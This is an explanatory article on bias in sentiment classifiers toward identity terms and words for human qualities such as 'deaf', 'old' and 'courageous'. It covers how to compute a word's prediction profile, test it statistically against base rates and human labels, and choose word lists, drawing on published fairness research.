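# How sentiment classifiers treat words for identities and human qualities

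## What sentiment classifiers do and which words are in question

A sentiment classifier is a program that gives a piece of text a label or a number for the feeling it expresses. The labels are usually positive, negative and neutral. The field, called sentiment analysis, took shape around 2000, when researchers began to sort customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Mohammad (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis*, traces its roots further back, to psychology. In the 1950s Osgood and colleagues asked people to rate words on scales such as heavy–light and strong–weak, and the most prominent dimension in the answers was good versus bad.

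A sentiment classifier needs some record of which words express which feelings, and that record includes words for people, such as "Muslim", "old", "deaf" and "courageous". If a classifier tends to output "negative" whenever "deaf" appears, every count based on its labels will make texts about deaf people seem more negative than they are. Checking for this requires knowing which labels the classifier can give, how it assigns them, and which label would have been correct.

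### What goes in and what comes out

The input can be a single word or a whole document, though most systems work on a sentence or a short post. The simplest systems choose between two labels. SiEBERT, one of the models that Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) ran on social media posts in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, outputs only positive or negative. Such a model computes a probability for each label, with the two adding up to one, and outputs the more probable label. The sentence "I scheduled the work for 3 weeks later", from a restaurant and services review site, expresses no feeling, but the model will still label it positive or negative, even if that label's probability is only 0.51.

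The sentence is one of 121,634 that Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers label for *DynaSent*. *DynaSent* argues that the two-label task wrongly assumes that every text conveys a positive or negative sentiment. A factual sentence about a person, such as "My neighbour is deaf", has no right answer in a two-label scheme, so a negative label there results partly from the lack of a third option.

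Three-label classifiers add "neutral", which helps if people agree on what it means. Older datasets use the label for several different things. A three-star review, for example, may express no feeling, or it may praise the food and criticize the service. Potts and colleagues therefore gave their workers separate options for "no sentiment" and "mixed sentiment", then had workers relabel part of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of film-review sentences. Of the roughly 230 sentences originally labeled neutral, a majority of the new raters judged only 44 to have no sentiment, 64 to be positive, 57 negative and 39 mixed. The rest had no majority. A model trained on the original labels therefore learns a "neutral" category that is closer to "lukewarm" than to "no sentiment".

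Other classifiers return a score, often from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 1, and the user divides the range into labels such as negative, neutral and positive, using cutoffs that differ between studies. Smirnov and colleagues counted scores from VADER, a popular word-list tool, as neutral only between −0.05 and 0.05. *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025), a study of posts in online health communities, used cutoffs of −0.1 and 0.1, so a post scoring 0.07 would be neutral there but positive under the cutoffs Smirnov and colleagues used.

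Developers also have to decide what feeling to attribute to the speaker when a sentence describes a sad event. Mohammad gives the example "The war in Syria has created a refugee crisis", which a person in distress or a newsreader might say. A developer can treat the speaker as neutral unless the wording shows otherwise, or can attribute the sadness of the event to the speaker. "Her grandfather went blind" raises the same question. A classifier may label it negative because its training labels follow the second convention, rather than because of a bias against blind people.

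### How the classifiers work

The oldest kind of classifier still in wide use looks words up in a list. The best-known example is *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014), a rule-based model for social media text. Each listed word has a fixed score, and rules adjust the scores for negations, intensifiers such as "very", and emoticons. The program adds up the adjusted scores and converts the sum *x* to a number between −1 and 1. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) gives the formula as *x* / √(*x*² + 15). A sum of 2 becomes 0.46, a sum of 4 becomes 0.72, and a text without any listed word scores exactly 0. Even a sum of 0.2 gives a result above the cut-off of 0.05, so one mildly scored word can decide the label of an otherwise factual sentence. TextBlob, another common tool, averages its word scores instead of summing them. As *When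 Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) points out, a great advantage of lists is that anyone can inspect what each word contributed. But a plain list ignores context. It scores "hugs" the same in both of Mohammad's examples, a mother who hugs her daughter and a pipeline that hugs a state border.

Models trained on labelled text have no such list. People label example sentences as positive, negative or neutral, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. In the 1990s and 2000s, engineers mostly chose by hand which features of a sentence the algorithm could use, such as whether a negation stands before a positive word. Since the 2010s, most models have learned their own numerical representations of words and sentences. Current models learn in two stages. BERT, a widely copied model from Google, first learned to represent words and sentences from about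 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 800 million words of books. Further training on a few thousand labelled sentences can then turn it into a sentiment classifier. Twitter-roBERTa, which many studies use, was trained in the same two stages. *AI in Mental Health* (2025) says the first stage used about 124 million tweets from 2018 to 2021, and interprets the model's output, one score per label, as its confidence in each label. Nobody assigns "deaf" a score during training. Any effect the word has on the label comes from the sentences used to train the model, and can only be found by testing.

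Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, can classify sentiment from a written instruction, without any training on sentiment labels. Smirnov and colleagues gave nine such models the same instruction to label a sentence "negative", "neutral" or "positive" and return the label in a fixed format. They also wrote the opening of the reply themselves, so that the model's next output had to be the label. Other researchers ask for a number. *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment* (2026) had several models score people's descriptions of a product, and asked most of them to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. A differently worded instruction can yield different labels, however, and these models have particular trouble with neutral text.

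Newer sentiment classifiers have not always matched human judgement better than older ones. Weigle (2026), in *Nobody Truly Agrees on Sentiment*, compared three purpose-built tools and three language models with six human raters on 100 tweets, and one of the purpose-built tools, Twitter-roBERTa, matched the raters best. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) likewise found that models trained on labelled Turkish text beat instructed language models on a three-label task. Weigle's language models were open-weight ones from 2025, so her ranking may not hold for the strongest systems of late 2026. Her finding that the six raters reached only fair agreement with one another is less likely to go out of date. Agreement was higher on the simpler question of whether a tweet was negative. Many texts, it seems, have no single correct label to check a program against.

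Sentiment classifiers are still widely used. Companies track what social media users write about their brands, and *AI social listening in 2026* (Mazereeuw, 2026) describes software that scans millions of posts for this purpose. Health researchers apply classifiers to patients' posts and to chatbots' replies about depression. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) reports that 2.6 million posts from a network where only AI agents write were classified as 35.7% positive, 54.4% neutral and 9.9% negative. It warns that cryptocurrency slang such as "moon" and "pump" may distort the scores.

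Researchers use sentiment classifiers to measure attitudes to social groups, and this use bears most directly on words for people. In *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026) collected 527 million Reddit posts about race, sexuality, age, ability, weight and skin tone, and ran three sentiment tools over them. The share of the same posts labelled negative ranges from 20% to 64%, depending on the tool. They conclude that an apparent difference between two groups may come from the tool and not from what people wrote.

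### Identity terms and human-quality words

An identity term is a word that names a social group or membership of one, such as "woman", "gay", "Black" or "Muslim". *SS-BERT* (2021) notes that some researchers say "group identifier" instead. A human-quality word names a trait or condition of a person, such as "old", "blind", "poor" or "courageous". The two classes overlap. Many deaf people regard being deaf as belonging to a community, and Hemmatian and colleagues treat age and ability as group distinctions like race. The separate names are still useful because human-quality words sometimes express praise or blame, while identity terms in their plain use do not.

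The words differ in prior polarity, the positive or negative feeling a word carries by its ordinary meaning, apart from any sentence. Mohammad distinguishes words that denote a good or bad evaluation, such as "excellent" and "terrible", from words that are only associated with one. "Party" is associated with good feeling and "death" with bad, though neither word means "good" or "bad".

"Courageous", like "excellent", is a word of praise, so a classifier is correct to score it as positive. Bias would appear as uneven scoring, for instance if "a courageous man" raised the score more than "a courageous woman" did. It could also appear as a weight so heavy that the word outweighed an openly hostile sentence around it.

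With "deaf" the standard is different, because the word states a fact about hearing and blames nobody. In a sentence that is otherwise neutral it should leave the label neutral, and a classifier that turns negative at "My deaf neighbour came to dinner" is making an error. The same holds for identity terms. But a high share of negative labels over many real sentences is weaker evidence, since people may write "deaf" most often when they complain of missing captions or rude officials, and those sentences are negative on any reading. (They also write of managers who are deaf to criticism.)

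The sentiment of "old" depends on what it describes. It is positive in "old friend", usually negative in "old phone", and neutral in "old woman", where it only states her age. The error to check for is spillover, in which a model has learned from product reviews that "old" is negative and scores descriptions of people the same way. "Poor" varies similarly, since it is a criticism in "poor service" but describes a lack of money in "poor family".

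These standards are hard to apply because the dispute is about association itself. Makers of word lists often ask people which feeling a word brings to mind. If most of them connect "blind" with something bad, the list gives the word a negative score, which accurately reflects what people associate with it. A classifier that relies on the list will then rate factual sentences about blind people as more negative. Whether to call the score a correct prior polarity or an inherited prejudice depends on what the classifier is for. If it is meant to detect the writer's feeling, the score is a mistake, because the association is not evidence of that feeling.

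### Where the idea of identity-term bias comes from

Researchers first stated the concern about such words clearly in work on a related task, detecting toxic comments, which are rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a classifier for this task in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, presented at a 2018 conference on AI and ethics. It was trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors talk to one another. Early versions of the classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

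The cause was an imbalance in the training data. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In the test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had about the same share, then about 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005), and a model that labeled them all toxic because of that word alone would have been right more often than not.

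Dixon and colleagues named the fault identity term bias. They define it as a model performing better on comments that contain some identity terms than on comments that contain others. The definition concerns errors, so a model that makes more mistakes on comments with "gay" is biased, but a high share of toxic labels for those comments is not bias in itself. To count mistakes, they put identity terms into templates, which are sentence patterns with a slot, such as "I am ___" and "I hate all ___". This produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic by design. For each term, they took the absolute difference between its false positive rate (the share of harmless examples that the model calls toxic) and the overall rate, then added up the differences. A larger sum means that the model's errors depend more on which group a sentence mentions.

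They distinguished this bias from unfairness, which depends on how a website uses the scores. A site that deletes high-scoring comments silences people who write about being gay. A site that holds every comment for review and starts with the highest scores would publish those people's comments first and make everyone else wait longer.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) later used real comments instead of templates, with references to identity marked by crowdworkers. This method also catches comments about a group that use none of the listed words. The idea carries over to sentiment, but the right answer is harder to establish. In toxicity detection, a plain statement of who someone is counts as non-toxic, but a sentiment classifier has a comparable default only if it has a neutral label.

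### Three ways to test a word

The quickest test is to score the word alone. The researcher enters "deaf" as the whole text and records the label or number. This is the same as looking up the entry in a word-list tool. With the other kinds of classifier, it isolates the word from any context, but the input hardly resembles anything people write.

A second approach runs the classifier on real sentences. To study "deaf", for example, a researcher pulls every sentence containing the word from a large set of reviews or posts, such as "The deaf couple at the next table ordered the fish", and records the label or score the classifier gives each one. The distribution of these results is the word's prediction profile. It reflects how people use the word, but it also reflects everything else in the sentences, including senses of the word the researcher isn't studying. Hemmatian and colleagues mention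 "black" in a chess match and "disabled" in a software update.

The swap test removes that mixture. The researcher runs the classifier on "My tall neighbour came to dinner", then on the same sentence with "deaf" in place of "tall", and compares the two outputs. Only that word has changed, so any difference comes from it. The replacement needs to be chosen with care, because some words should change the score. With "courageous" in place of "tall", the score ought to rise, and a classifier that didn't respond would be faulty.

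## How a word's prediction profile is computed

A researcher needs only a classifier, a collection of sentences and a list of words to compute a prediction profile, so even a commercial classifier whose workings outsiders can't inspect can be profiled. The arithmetic is simple. It is harder to decide what to compare the result with, and to notice when it reflects something other than how the classifier handles the word.

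### Counting the labels

After choosing the words, the researcher gathers the sentences that contain them. The rules for matching sentences to words affect the counts. A simple approach is to ignore capitalization and match only whole words, so that "deafness" does not count as "deaf". A sentence that uses "deaf" twice is counted once for that word, and a sentence with both "deaf" and "old" goes into both profiles.

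The classifier then labels the whole collection, including the sentences without any listed word, because the comparison will need them. After that the researcher counts. With *w* for the word and *y* for a label, the share is

*p*(*y*|*w*) = (number of sentences with *w* that get label *y*) / (number of sentences with *w*).

A three-label classifier gives each word three such shares, which add up to one, and together they are the word's profile.

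The computation uses no human labels because its aim is to describe the classifier. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification*, also leave out human labels for this reason. To score how important a word is to a label, they take the documents to which a model gave that label, add up the model's attention weights on the word (internal numbers for how much each word contributes), and divide by the word's total frequency. If they counted each occurrence as one instead of using its attention weight, their score would be almost exactly *p*(*y*|*w*).

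### Comparing with the base rate

A negative share of 55% could be high or low, depending on the collection. In complaints to an airline, it would be very low. Researchers therefore usually compare the share with the base rate *p*₀, which is the share of the same label over the whole collection.

Take an invented example. A collection has 10,000 sentences, and the classifier calls 4,000 of them negative, so *p*₀ is 0.40. "Deaf" occurs in 200 sentences, and the classifier calls 110 of those negative. That makes *p* = 0.55, or 15 points above the base rate. Some gap would appear by luck alone, since 200 sentences picked at random will seldom contain exactly 80 negative ones. The z-statistic measures the gap against the size that luck usually produces:

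*z* = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of sentences with the word. The denominator is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or about 0.035, so *z* is about 4.3. For a single word chosen in advance, researchers conventionally treat a *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 as significant, because chance alone would produce a value that extreme only 5% of the time.

Audits usually test more than one word, though. With 1,000 words, a 5% cutoff would flag about 50 of them even if the classifier had no tendency. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 1,000 words, this leaves 0.005% per word and raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 4.06. "Deaf" still passes, but it would have failed if the classifier had called 108 of the sentences negative instead of 110.

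The formula is standard. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) apply it to the human labels in training data. They set *p*₀ to an even split between the labels because they believe no single word should predict a label. They tested 28,000 words at a stricter 1% level, which puts the threshold at about 5. The threshold rises slowly as the word list grows.

The number of sentences matters far more. With a base rate of 40% and the threshold for 1,000 words, the negative share has to exceed roughly these values:

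| Sentences with the word | Negative share needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 84% |
| 50 | 68% |
| 200 | 54% |
| 2,000 | 44% |
| 20,000 | 41% |

A word with ten sentences or fewer cannot pass the significance test, even if all of them are negative. A very common word can pass with a gap too small to matter, such as a quarter of a point in a million sentences. A profile should therefore include the size of the gap as well as its *z*.

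Ranking words by share alone puts some rare words too high. A word that appears in five sentences, all of them negative, has a share of 100% and ranks first, although its *z* is only 2.7. Pointwise mutual information, a popular measure of association, has the same weakness. It is the logarithm of the ratio of *p*(*y*|*w*) to the base rate, and Gardner and colleagues note that a strict ranking by it would return words that appear only once. Researchers usually deal with this by setting an arbitrary minimum frequency.

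The choice of measure can change which words rank as most biased. In *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021) treated the labels that a classifier assigned to an image like the words of a text, and ranked them by how much more they went with "man" than with "woman", or the reverse. They compared the two identity labels directly instead of using a base rate. For example, they compared the share of "bike" among pictures labelled "woman" with its share among pictures labelled "man". They then repeated the ranking with other measures of association. Two of these, a variant of pointwise mutual information and the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, had only 7 labels in common among their top 100. Because a list of a classifier's "most biased" words depends partly on the formula, auditors should choose the formula before anyone looks at the ranking.

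### Comparing with human labels

Luck is a poor explanation for the 15-point gap for "deaf", but the gap alone doesn't show whether the classifier has made any mistakes. Borkan and colleagues compare comments that mention a group with all other comments, which they call the background, and warn that not every difference in scores implies a harmful bias.

Human labels on the same sentences can separate the classifier's errors from negative feeling that the texts express. Suppose that, in the invented example, human labellers also call 40% of the whole collection negative, and they call 100 of the 200 "deaf" sentences negative. The label profile of "deaf" is then 50% negative, 10 points above the collection. So 10 of the classifier's 15 points reflect negative feeling that people also read in the text, and the remaining 5 are the excess, the amount by which the classifier is more negative than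 the humans.

This division works here because the classifier and the humans both label 40% of the collection negative. If the classifier had labeled 45% negative and the humans 40%, its overall negative share would be five points too high, and an excess of five points for "deaf" would not be unusual.

The *z* formula above is unsuitable for testing whether an excess of 10 sentences in 200 is more than luck, because both sets of labels belong to the same sentences. The test should use only the sentences on which the labels differ. Suppose the classifier and the humans agree that 94 sentences are negative and 84 are not, while the classifier alone calls 16 negative and the humans alone call 6 negative. If the disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a split of 11 to 11 would be typical. McNemar's test, the standard paired test, divides the difference by the square root of the total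 number of disagreements, (16 − 6) / √22, which gives 2.1. This is slightly above the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level, but an exact calculation gives a probability of 5.2%, which narrowly misses that level. With a correction for testing 1,000 words, the excess would be far from significant. At the same rate of disagreement, this one word would need about 725 labelled sentences to reach significance after the correction.

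The audit provides strong evidence that the classifier labels "deaf" sentences negative unusually often, but only weak evidence that those labels are wrong. I expect the same of many real audits, since classifier labels cost almost nothing and human labels are expensive.

Sometimes the excess is too large to need a test. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, trained a classifier on a widely used set of tweets labelled as sexist, racist or neither, then ran it on 500 other tweets that contained "football" or "sport". The classifier called 70% of them abusive, while the researchers read them and judged at most 5% to be abusive, so the excess was at least 65 percentage points. The training set included many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, and those were very often sexist.

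The reliability of an excess depends on the human labels used to compute it. Borkan and colleagues say that their method assumes reliable labels and that this assumption fails in some uses. Sentiment is probably one of them, since Weigle's six raters reached only fair agreement on tweets. A different group of labellers could easily raise or lower an excess of five points.

Counting labels also hides score shifts that don't cross a cutoff. If a classifier slightly lowers the score of every "deaf" sentence but none becomes "negative", the profile of labels does not change. Borkan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing scores among examples with the same human label. They calculate how often a random example from the background scores higher than a random example from the group. Without a shift, this happens half the time. Their measure, the average equality gap, is the difference between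 this proportion and one half, so it runs from −0.5 to 0.5. In their simulated data, it was the only one of their measures that detected a small, uniform shift.

### What the swap test adds

Suppose that in a swap test on the same 200 sentences, with "tall" in place of "deaf", 6 sentences stop being negative and none become negative. The negative share falls from 55% to 52%, so the swap effect is 3 points. (Ventura, Greco and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features*, use a close relative of this test, altering groups of words and pooling the changes in prediction over a collection.)

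The example now has three figures for one word: 15 points above the base rate, 5 points of excess and 3 points from the swap. The 3 points need not overlap with the 5 at all, because the swap effect and the excess can come from different sentences. Humans call "The deaf man shouted at the waiter for an hour" negative. If the classifier does so only because of "deaf", the sentence counts towards the swap effect but not towards the excess, since the label is right. Humans might call "The deaf man waited for the captions to load" neutral. If the classifier calls it negative because of "waited", the sentence adds to the excess, but swapping "deaf" for "tall" would not change the label.

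The swap effect also depends on the replacement word. "Tall" may itself make the prediction slightly more positive, and "hearing" or "young" would give different results. In some sentences, the swap also changes what is being described, as when "a deaf school" becomes "a tall school".

### How many sentences are enough

The z-test relies on an approximation that works well for large samples. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) proposes a more cautious method based on Bernstein's inequality, a theorem that limits how much an average is likely to differ from its true value. For a difference between two groups, such as a classifier's error rates on sentences with and without a word, the method gives a range that contains the true difference with at least 95% confidence.

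His main example is an imagined system that works out whom a pronoun refers to and is 5 points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. Assuming two groups of equal size and the largest possible variance, he calculates that establishing this gap would take 11,903 sentences. WinoBias, the largest test set of this kind at the time, had 3,160, which could establish only gaps of 9.75 points or more. He concludes that the existing test sets could identify bias only in the most egregious cases.

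That conclusion is probably too strong. In an ordinary test of two proportions near one half, a 5-point gap would be significant with about 1,540 sentences in total. The bound requires many more because it has to hold for any distribution and because Ethayarajh assumes the worst possible variance. In his own check, he drew samples as small as 100 from a labelled dataset whose true differences he knew. His 95% ranges contained the true value every time, which suggests they were too wide, since ranges of the right width would have missed it occasionally.

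Even the ordinary test needs more sentences than many words have. In the invented collection, "deaf" and another word that also occurs 200 times would have to differ by about 10 points for the test to detect a difference, before any correction for multiple testing. Under Ethayarajh's assumptions, they would have to differ by about 28. When an audit finds no difference between two uncommon words, the most likely explanation is often that it had too few sentences to find one.

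### What can distort a profile

Larger samples do not help if the sentences with a word differ from the rest in some other way. The most common difference is topic. If many of the "deaf" sentences complain about missing captions, they should be compared with other complaints about captions. Suppose those are 55% negative whether or not they mention deaf people. Topic then accounts for the whole 15-point gap. Where the topics are less obvious, topic modelling, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, can help identify them. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) used it on a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled for abuse and found that the harmless comments tended to be about subjects specific to Wikipedia.

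A topic in the training data causes a different problem. The classifier that called football tweets abusive had learned a false rule from its training tweets and applied it to tweets from elsewhere. Comparing similar texts removes the first problem from a profile, but it should not remove this one, which is a real fault of the classifier.

Words with several senses, such as "black", also distort profiles. Suppose that in 40 of the 200 "deaf" sentences somebody is deaf to complaints or to reason, and that the classifier calls 36 of those negative. Of the 160 sentences that are about deafness, 74 are negative, or 46%, and *z* drops from 4.3 to 1.6. The figurative uses, though a minority, would have produced most of the result. Reading a hundred sentences per word can reveal this problem with little effort, which makes it one of the most worthwhile steps in an audit.

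The *z* formula also assumes that each sentence is a separate piece of evidence, which fails when a few people wrote many of them. The tweets on which Wiegand and colleagues trained their classifier are an extreme case. One account wrote 99% of the racist ones, so a profile of "Islam" computed from this collection would mostly describe one person's writing. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete downloaded the same collection in late 2018, when some tweets had already disappeared, and found that two users had written 65% of the hateful messages.

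Milder repetition also matters. Say the 200 "deaf" sentences come from 40 people who wrote five each, and the labels on each person's sentences correlate at 0.3. By the standard correction for clustered samples, they count as only about 91 independent sentences, and *z* falls to 2.9, below the threshold for 1,000 words. Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author, but this requires authorship information, which dataset publishers often leave out to protect privacy.

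### Choosing the words

An audit can only find problems with the words on its list. Short lists of a few religions, two genders and some ethnic groups are easy to handle, but they leave out most of the ways people describe one another. *I'm sorry to hear that* (Smith, Hall and colleagues, 2022) presents HolisticBias, the most thorough attempt at a broader list. It contains 594 descriptors on 13 axes, including ability, age, body type, religion and socioeconomic class.

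The Meta researchers began with their own examples. They added words with similar representations in a language model, along with synonyms and antonyms from a dictionary database. Then they asked more than two dozen people, including members of the groups concerned and experts on disability and racial justice, what was missing or badly worded. The list keeps some terms that the people described dislike, such as "handicapped", because users will type them anyway. It leaves out slurs, which a simple blocklist can catch, and includes invented words such as "blicket", which show how a model handles a descriptor absent from its training data.

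Smith and colleagues intended the descriptors for use in templates, and combined them with 26 sentence patterns and a set of nouns to make about 460,000 sentences. They ran a classifier for offensive messages on some of these sentences. It gave high scores to patterns such as "I love ___" when they were filled with "hideous" or "trailer trash", but also with "gay" or "with a limb difference", a descriptor that few shorter lists would have included.

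The list needs some adapting before it can be used for profiles from real text. Many descriptors are phrases, which a search for single words will miss, and many are so rare that even a large collection has only a handful of sentences for them. Templates avoid the second problem by giving every descriptor the same number of sentences. Some entries are also ambiguous outside the templates. "Ace", "pan" and "poly" are on the list as sexual orientations or relationship styles, but in product reviews "pan" nearly always means a frying pan. The vocabulary is American, and the nationalities are limited to countries from which many people have moved to the United States. The length of the list is the smallest problem, since testing 594 words for one label requires a *z* of only about 3.9.

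The choice of words matters even more when a researcher averages over a list to say something about a group. Antoniak and Mimno's *Bad Seeds* (2021) examined the origins of 178 word lists from 18 much-cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier work, and often nobody had explained the original choice. Some lists contained the prejudice they were supposed to measure. One for "ugliness" included "fat" and "wrinkled". Another, for "domestic work", included "mom", so using it to test whether women are associated with domestic work would partly compare words for women with each other.

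Antoniak and Mimno then tested several published lists of words for women on two sets of book reviews, measuring how close each list lay to a set of unpleasant words. The results were similar across lists in reviews of romances but varied widely in reviews of history and biography, so a scholar comparing the two genres could have reached different conclusions with different lists. These measurements used word vectors, which are numerical representations of words learned from the texts, rather than a classifier's labels, so the size of the effect may not carry over to prediction profiles. But a group's average prediction also depends on which words are in the list. An average for "disability words" will be lower with "paralyzed" and "handicapped" on the list than with "deaf" and "wheelchair user", if the classifier scores the first pair as more negative. Antoniak and Mimno recommend tracing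 where a list came from, publishing it in full with the reasons for it, and repeating the measurement with other lists. Reporting each word separately before averaging would also help.

### Using sentences whose correct label is known

Much of the trouble so far comes from not knowing which labels are correct. One way to avoid this is to run the classifier only on text whose correct label is known beforehand. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) did this for hate speech in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, using 12,500 *New York Times* articles balanced across 25 words for groups, such as "muslim", "gay", "women" and "black". The newspaper does not publish hate speech except in quotations, so practically every article that a model flags is a mistake. The label profile is therefore close to zero for every word, and almost all of the prediction profile is excess.

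A BERT model trained on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, wrongly flagged about 22% of the articles. One trained on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, flagged about 8% of a smaller set of 5,000 articles containing ten of the words. The wrongly flagged text included a sentence that described ethnic hatred between Africans without expressing any hatred.

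The researchers then tried to fix the models. Deleting the 25 words from the training and test texts cut the Gab model's false alarms to about 10%, but the model also found fewer of the hateful posts, 60% instead of 67%. Their own method keeps the words and adds a penalty during training whenever a group word affects the score independently of the words around it. A strong penalty also cut false alarms to about 10%, and the model still found 69% of the hateful posts, though more of the posts it flagged were harmless. A weak penalty left about 17% of the articles flagged and did not reduce accuracy on the Gab posts.

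Deleting the group words roughly halved the errors, which suggests that those words caused about half of them. The other errors must have had different causes, perhaps the violence and conflict that news articles often report. A set of articles without any group words would have made this easier to judge, but the test did not include one. Kennedy and colleagues also took the 25 words from those with the most weight in a simpler hate-speech model, so the words were likely to cause errors, and the error rates are weak evidence about identity terms in general.

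To test a sentiment classifier, a researcher would need sentences that people agree are neutral, such as those that crowdworkers for Potts and colleagues labeled "no sentiment". Newspaper articles are unsuitable because many are negative. Every negative label on a neutral sentence is an error, and the error rates for "deaf", "tall" and "old" can be compared directly. But a classifier could label every neutral sentence correctly and still misread praise or complaints that mention deaf people.

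## Whether any single word should predict the label

If a classifier is judged against the base rate or the human labels, a word may be associated with one label. If people read most sentences with "courageous" as positive, a classifier that does the same has made no error. Gardner and colleagues argue for a stricter standard, under which no single word should carry any information about the label in a task that requires understanding language. Under this standard, every correlation between a word and a label is spurious, meaning that a program should not rely on it. The human labels are therefore already skewed if sentences with "deaf" are mostly labelled negative or sentences with "courageous" mostly positive.

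### The argument from "amazing"

They call such a task a competency problem. With two labels, this means that *p*(*y*|*w*) is exactly one half for every word *w*, so a reader can find the label only from how the words combine.

Gardner and colleagues use the example of "amazing" in film reviews. They accept that reviews with the word are more often positive than negative, but they object when a program learns to judge a review by that word alone. Fluent speakers don't do this because they know that "amazing" also turns up after "not" and in sentences like "It's amazing that anyone paid for this". A program that judges by the word alone has learned how reviewers tend to use it, but not how a sentence expresses a feeling.

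They concede that the correlation is useful to anyone who only wants to sort reviews accurately. A company that counts complaints, for example, has no reason to want a classifier that ignores "amazing". The argument is therefore strongest as advice on how to test whether a program understands language, and much weaker as a general definition of bias.

### How a collector's habits skew a word

Gardner and colleagues also explain where the skews come from, using a simple model of data collection. In the model, a collector builds a dataset by drawing sentences from a pool in which half the sentences containing "amazing" are positive. When a sentence contains "amazing" but has a negative label, the collector finds it odd and, with probability *r*, rejects it and draws another.

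Out of 1,000 sentences with "amazing", the collector keeps all 500 positive ones but only 500 × (1 − *r*) of the negative ones. The positive share becomes

500 / (500 + 500(1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

The replacement draws go through the same filter, so they don't alter the share. With *r* = 0 the share stays at one half, and with *r* = 1 every remaining sentence is positive. Rejecting only one mismatch in five (*r* = 0.2) leaves 500 positive sentences out of 900, or 0.556.

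A skew that small can't be detected in a small dataset. With an expected share of one half, this word's *z* is √*n*/9, where *n* is the number of sentences that contain it. With 100 sentences, *z* is 1.1. It reaches 4, roughly the threshold when testing 1,000 words, at about 1,300 sentences.

With more data from the same source, more words fail the test. Extra sentences reduce the random scatter around the expected share, but that share stays at 1/(2 − *r*). With 5,200 sentences containing the word, 55.6% are still positive, and *z* has risen to 8. Hiring more people helps only if their habits differ enough to cancel out. Shared prejudices, ordinary word frequencies and the instructions everyone received will not cancel.

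Gardner and colleagues model collectors as rejecting sentences. The model is meant to approximate the resulting data, whether or not collectors actually work that way.

Editing the data afterwards can also fail to remove word skews. In an earlier project, people made small changes to film reviews that reversed the label every time, and the word skews in the edited reviews looked the same as before. This is probably because turning praise into complaint replaces "amazing" with a word like "awful", while the opposite edit puts "amazing" into a positive review. According to the theory of Gardner and colleagues, edits should reverse the label only about half the time. Edits to a set of yes/no questions came close to that rate, and almost all of the set's skews disappeared.

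### Do models pick up these skews?

A skewed dataset matters less if models trained on it ignore the skew. To test whether they do, Gardner and colleagues used natural language inference, in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). They took one model trained on SNLI, a large inference dataset, and another trained on RTE, which has about a hundredth of the data.

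They assigned each word that occurred at least 20 times to the label with which it had its highest *z*. For each label they then picked the 50 words with the highest *z* and the 50 with the lowest. They gave the model one word at a time, once in place of the first sentence and once in place of the second, with the other left empty, and averaged the probability it assigned to the label. The high-*z* words raised that probability, compared with the low-*z* words, by these amounts in percentage points:

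| Label | Model trained on SNLI | Model trained on RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 14.7 | 2.2 |
| Contradiction | 12.5 | not reported |
| Neutral | 7.9 | not reported |

So the models had learned the skews, even for ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "near". But a lone preposition is a strange input, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a model may treat the same word differently inside a sentence. The experiment also used no sentiment data. Many words predict the label in sentiment analysis because of what they mean, whereas it is odd for "near" to predict anything in inference.

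Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, looked at whole inputs instead. Their main task was question matching, in which a program decides whether two Chinese questions mean the same thing. They called a word biased if it occurred in at least three training examples and at least 80% of those had the same label. The word for "handy" occurred in 35 pairs, of which 33 matched. Overall, 27% of the words were biased, and 41% of the training pairs contained at least one biased word.

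The definition is too loose for those counts to mean much. About 58% of the training pairs matched, so even if labels were assigned at random in that proportion, roughly 27% of the words that occur exactly three times would have the same label each time. Du and colleagues have better evidence about the models from LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. Biased words ranked among the top four contributors about 80% of the time on two test sets and 68% on a third, well above the rate for randomly chosen words.

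When a biased word contributed most to a prediction, the models usually leaned further towards that word's label. On one test set, words tied to matches raised the ratio of predicted to actual matches by 26% on average, but words tied to non-matches shifted predictions slightly away from non-matches. Du and colleagues attribute this exception to a second shortcut, the number of words that the two questions share.

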